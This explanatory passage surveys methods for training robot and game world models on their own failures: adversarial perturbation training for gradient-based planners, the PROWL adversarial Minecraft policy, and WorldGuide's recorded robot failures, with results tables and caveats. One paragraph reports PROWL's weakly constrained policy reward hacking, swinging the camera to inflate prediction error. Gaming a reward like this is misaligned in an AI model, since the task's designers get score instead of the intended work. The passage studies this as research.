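Engineers who know that a model has such regions can try to train the errors away. Adversarial World Modeling, from *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (December 2025), does this without a simulator, for planners that use gradients. Such a planner starts with a random sequence of actions, rolls it out in the model, and calculates how the predicted distance to the goal would change if each action changed slightly. It then adjusts all the actions at once and repeats the process, up to 300 times. This takes far fewer rollouts than the cross-entropy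 method, but the planner can get stuck where the predicted distance is flat or has a false minimum.

Let z be the latent state of a recorded image, a the recorded action, z′ the next latent state and f the model. Training solves

min over f of the average over the data of { max over δ_z and δ_a of ‖f(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² }

where no entry of δ_z may exceed ε_z in size and no entry of δ_a may exceed ε_a. The program approximates the inner maximum with the fast gradient sign method:

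1. Draw a random perturbation within the limits.
2. Calculate the gradient of the squared error with respect to each entry of the perturbation.
3. Move each entry by 1.25 times its limit in the direction that increases the error. Only the sign of the gradient counts, so an entry with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a huge gradient.
4. Cut back any entry that exceeds its limit.
5. Train the model to predict z′ from the perturbed state and action.

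With a limit of 0.08, an entry that starts at 0.03 moves to 0.13 and is cut back to 0.08, while one that starts at −0.05 moves to 0.05. Most entries end at the limit, where the error is usually largest. Repeating steps 2 to 4 several times makes the attack stronger, but it led to similar planning results, and each repetition needs another gradient calculation.

In step 5, the target is still the recorded next state, even though a slightly different action would really have led somewhere slightly different. For a model with one input, the effect is easy to calculate. If the model's error at a recorded input is r and its prediction changes by b for each unit of input, the worst perturbation of size ε turns the squared error r² into

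(|r| + ε|b|)²

Even a perfect model, with r = 0, has a loss of ε²b², so the training penalises models whose predictions change steeply. This makes the planner's gradients better behaved but could be harmful at the cart's wall. Suppose a recorded transition ends just short of contact, with a velocity of 1 m/s, and a small shift in position would cause a bounce. A perfect model predicts −1 m/s for the shifted position, and training treats this correct prediction as an error of 2 m/s. This adversarial training protects against small input errors, and it may smooth away the sudden changes that planners exploit.

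The experiments nevertheless show large gains. They compare DINO-WM without fine-tuning, with adversarial fine-tuning, and with an online alternative that trains on the actual outcomes of the planner's actions in the simulator. In PointMaze, a ball must roll to a target in a maze. The table gives success rates in percent for goals 25 steps away. The gradient-based planner uses Adam, a standard optimiser, to adjust the actions.

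| Task | Planner | DINO-WM | Online alternative | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | Gradient, single plan | 54 | 52 | 82 |
| PushT | Gradient, replanning | 76 | 76 | 92 |
| PushT | Cross-entropy, replanning | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | Gradient, single plan | 24 | 14 | 70 |
| PointMaze | Gradient, replanning | 68 | 88 | 94 |
| PointMaze | Cross-entropy, replanning | 90 | 96 | 98 |
| Wall | Gradient, single plan | 10 | 18 | 34 |
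| Wall | Gradient, replanning | 80 | 80 | 94 |
| Wall | Cross-entropy, replanning | 82 | 90 | 94 |

All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 episodes per entry, so a difference of a few points could be chance. The improvements on PushT and PointMaze for gradient-based planning without replanning are too large to be chance. With replanning, the gradient-based planner with the adversarial model did at least as well as the cross-entropy method with the original model, in about a tenth of the time.

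These gains could come from smoother gradients, more accurate predictions or both. The cross-entropy method doesn't use gradients, so its results are a partial test. With a single plan, adversarial training raised its success rate from 78% to 94% on PushT but lowered it from 90% to 88% on PointMaze. On a task where a robot arm rearranges small particles, gradient-based plans ended closer to the target shape with the adversarial model, while cross-entropy plans ended further from it. Smoother gradients therefore seem to account for much of the benefit.

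The online alternative, which trains on the failures that planning causes, outperformed the adversarial model in some cases. With plain gradient descent and replanning on Wall, its success rate was 38%, compared with 14% for the adversarial model. With goals 50 steps away in PointMaze, it was 96%, compared with 88%. But online training lowered the success rate of single cross-entropy plans in PointMaze from 90% to 62%. The training data came from the gradient-based planner, and correcting a model for one planner's failures can apparently make it worse for another.

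The two methods also differ in how much computation they need. A 25-step rollout took about 1 second in the PushT simulator and 4.5 seconds in the Wall simulator, compared with 0.03 seconds in the model. The online method used 6,000 simulator rollouts for PushT and 1,920 for Wall, which would take roughly 1.6 and 2.4 hours if run one after another, and it had to plan each one first. The adversarial method needed no simulator, but it processed about 20,000 PushT trajectories on eight GPUs, while the online method used four GPUs.

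*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compares the model's error on recorded trajectories with its error on planned ones. The original PushT model had a larger error on planned trajectories, but after either kind of fine-tuning it no longer did. This could be because error fell on planned trajectories or rose on recorded ones, and the formula above gives a reason to expect some rise on recorded ones. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much fine-tuning reduced average accuracy.

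### A Minecraft player rewarded for prediction errors

Small perturbations stay close to the recordings. Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *PROWL*, search more widely by training a policy to act in ways that the world model predicts badly, much as Dann and colleagues did on small control tasks. Their world model has 1.3 billion parameters and generates Minecraft video from past frames and a player's actions. They first trained it on recordings of people looking for caves, then repeated this cycle in MineRL, a research version of Minecraft:

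1. The policy plays an episode in the real game.
2. The world model receives the opening frames and the policy's actions and predicts the frames that follow.
3. The program scores the episode by the model's error.
4. A buffer keeps the 256 episodes with the highest priority.
5. The policy is updated to find larger errors.
6. After every 24 episodes, the world model trains on an equal mix of buffer episodes and human recordings, and the program scores the whole buffer again.

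Each episode's priority combines an error in appearance with an error in motion. The first is the distance between predicted and real compressed frames. The second compares how far each part of the picture appears to move from frame to frame in the predicted and real video. The motion error is needed because a frame can look right and still show the result of the wrong action. In one clip with a sharp camera turn, two versions of the model had nearly the same error by every measure of appearance, but one had a motion error of over 60 pixels and the other only 20 to 30. The priority also includes the change in an episode's error since the last scoring, so episodes lose priority once the model has learned to predict them and keep it while the model still predicts them badly.

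The policy starts as a copy of VPT, an existing policy that learned Minecraft from videos of people playing. A penalty limits how far it may depart from VPT, so it maximises

score − c × KL(policy ‖ VPT)

Suppose VPT turns the camera sharply on 10% of steps, and the new policy could raise its score by 1 if it did so on 90%. The KL divergence is then 0.8 × log 9, or 1.76 nats per step. With c = 0.5, the penalty is 0.88, which is less than the gain, so the change is worthwhile. With c = 1, the penalty is 1.76, and the policy does better by turning the camera sharply on fewer than 90% of steps.

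With c = 0.5, the policy learned to swing the camera around about twice as fast as the policies with stronger limits did. The world model's error on the buffer stayed high, and the rollouts developed visual artefacts. Güzel and colleagues describe this as reward hacking. The model could in principle learn to predict such footage, but doing so takes capacity away from more useful situations. Dann and colleagues had handled a similar problem by adding the task's own reward to the adversary's.

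Training on the policy's episodes improved the predictions when the limits were stronger. The fairest baseline used the same amount of training but collected its episodes with the unchanged VPT. The table compares errors on 300 recordings of people doing three other Minecraft tasks, such as building a waterfall. The hardest clips are those on which the original model had the largest compressed-frame error.

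| Clips | Error | Original model | Episodes from VPT | PROWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Compressed frames | 0.651 | 0.645 | 0.629 |
| All 300 | Motion | 28.2 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Hardest 25% | Compressed frames | 0.880 | 0.818 | 0.810 |
| Hardest 25% | Motion | 32.4 | 27.9 | 26.1 |
| Hardest 10% | Compressed frames | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.903 |
| Hardest 10% | Motion | 37.1 | 31.6 | 29.4 |

PROWL had the lowest error in every row, so average accuracy improved along with accuracy on hard clips. However, most of the improvement on the hardest clips also occurred with unmodified VPT. Some of it may come from how the clips were selected, since other models will tend to do better on clips chosen because one model did badly on them. Compared with the VPT baseline, the adversary reduced motion error by 4% on all clips and 7% on the hardest tenth, which is consistent with it finding rare failures.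 Error on compressed frames did not follow this pattern, falling by 2.5% on all clips and 1.6% on the hardest tenth.

A second version of PROWL, with a stronger limit (c = 1.5) and more weight on motion, also improved on the original cave task. It reduced the compressed-frame error from 0.557 to 0.526, while the baseline reduced it to 0.544. It helped most on episodes that other adversarial policies had found, where the error was 0.826 for the original model, 0.727 for the baseline and 0.685 for this version. In longer rollouts, a measure of visual difference after 200 frames was 0.695 for this version, compared with 0.743 for the original model and 0.745 for the baseline.

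Güzel and colleagues trained only one model per setting and chose in advance which of the two versions to use for each test, so the results don't show that a single model has all these advantages. Mixing in human recordings probably helped preserve average accuracy. The adversarial policies also found 27 combinations of actions, such as turning, sprinting and sidestepping at once, that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the VPT episodes. The policy with c = 0.5 found none of them. PROWL's motion error on the 27 combinations was 9% lower than the baseline's.

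The limit keeps the failures close to what a human player might cause, which suits a world model for a video game. But a planner can choose actions that a human player would not, so a policy kept close to human behaviour could miss action sequences like those that sent the predicted ball through the cup. Nobody has yet tested whether PROWL's world model leads to better plans, as the experiments measure only prediction errors.

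### Supplying failures as data

An engineer who knows how a task goes wrong can record failures without searching for them. *WorldGuide* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this for robot arms that follow instructions in everyday language, such as placing an object on a stand. A world model trained only on successful demonstrations may predict success even when the gripper closes beside the object, because its training data contains hardly any missed grasps.

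They collected failures in two ways. In the simulator, they moved objects, added noise to the controls and scripted mistakes, which produced obvious failures. They also ran versions of the robot's policy saved partway through training, which made subtler mistakes such as letting go slightly too early. The resulting data for one benchmark, LIBERO, contained 2,000 successes and 2,000 failures.

A model trained on failures can still miss what caused them, because a few millimetres at the moment of contact can decide the outcome while barely changing the predicted features or the average loss. In a second stage of training, Liu and colleagues therefore paired each successful segment with the most similar segment from a failed attempt at the same task, close to the moment when it went wrong. An extra loss pushed the model's predictions for the two segments apart until they differed by a set margin.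 They then froze the world model and used it to train the policy to choose actions whose predicted outcome resembled success. The trained policy controls the robot without the world model.

The table shows the success rates (%) of policies trained with different world models. RoboTwin and SimplerEnv are two more simulated benchmarks, and SimplerEnv includes two robots.

| World model used in training | RoboTwin, standard scenes | RoboTwin, varied scenes | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, Google robot | SimplerEnv, WidowX |
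|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 68.8 | 60.2 |
| Successes only | 82.4 | 81.9 | 97.5 | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Successes and failures | 83.0 | 83.5 | 97.8 | 70.7 | 63.4 |
| Same, with matched pairs | 85.7 | 86.1 | 98.4 | 72.0 | 64.8 |

Adding failures raised success by only 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points, and the matched pairs added another 0.6 to 2.7. Any one of these differences could be chance, but the order is the same in all five columns. When Liu and colleagues instead paired successes with random failures from the same task, the RoboTwin rates fell to 78.3% and 77.1%, below those of a policy trained without a world model. Random pairs differ in many ways unrelated to the failure, such as where the objects stood, and the model may learn those differences instead.

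The matched pairs also made failure easier to detect in the model's predictions. Given one failed and one successful attempt, a simple classifier using the predicted features rated the failed one as more likely to fail 81% of the time before the second stage and 87% afterwards. For short segments early in an attempt, this figure fell slightly, from 63% to 60%, perhaps because little has gone wrong by then.

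In real-robot trials with tight tolerances, WorldGuide succeeded in 11 of 60 attempts, compared with 7 of 60 for each of two other policies. Chance could easily explain that difference, so the evidence for the method comes mainly from simulation. Liu and colleagues report the policy's success and how well the model separates failures from successes, but not the model's average prediction error before and after training on failures. A loss of accuracy on ordinary movements could therefore have gone unnoticed.

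Recorded failures can be closer to real use than those in PROWL or the PushT grid, because some come from earlier versions of the policy that the robot will run. But a half-trained policy makes some mistakes that the finished policy doesn't, and the finished policy may fail in new ways. The recordings also stop soon after each failure, because long sequences of repeated attempts would dominate the data. The model's training data therefore included little of what happens after a missed grasp. On the real robot, all the policies often repeated the failed movement instead of recovering.
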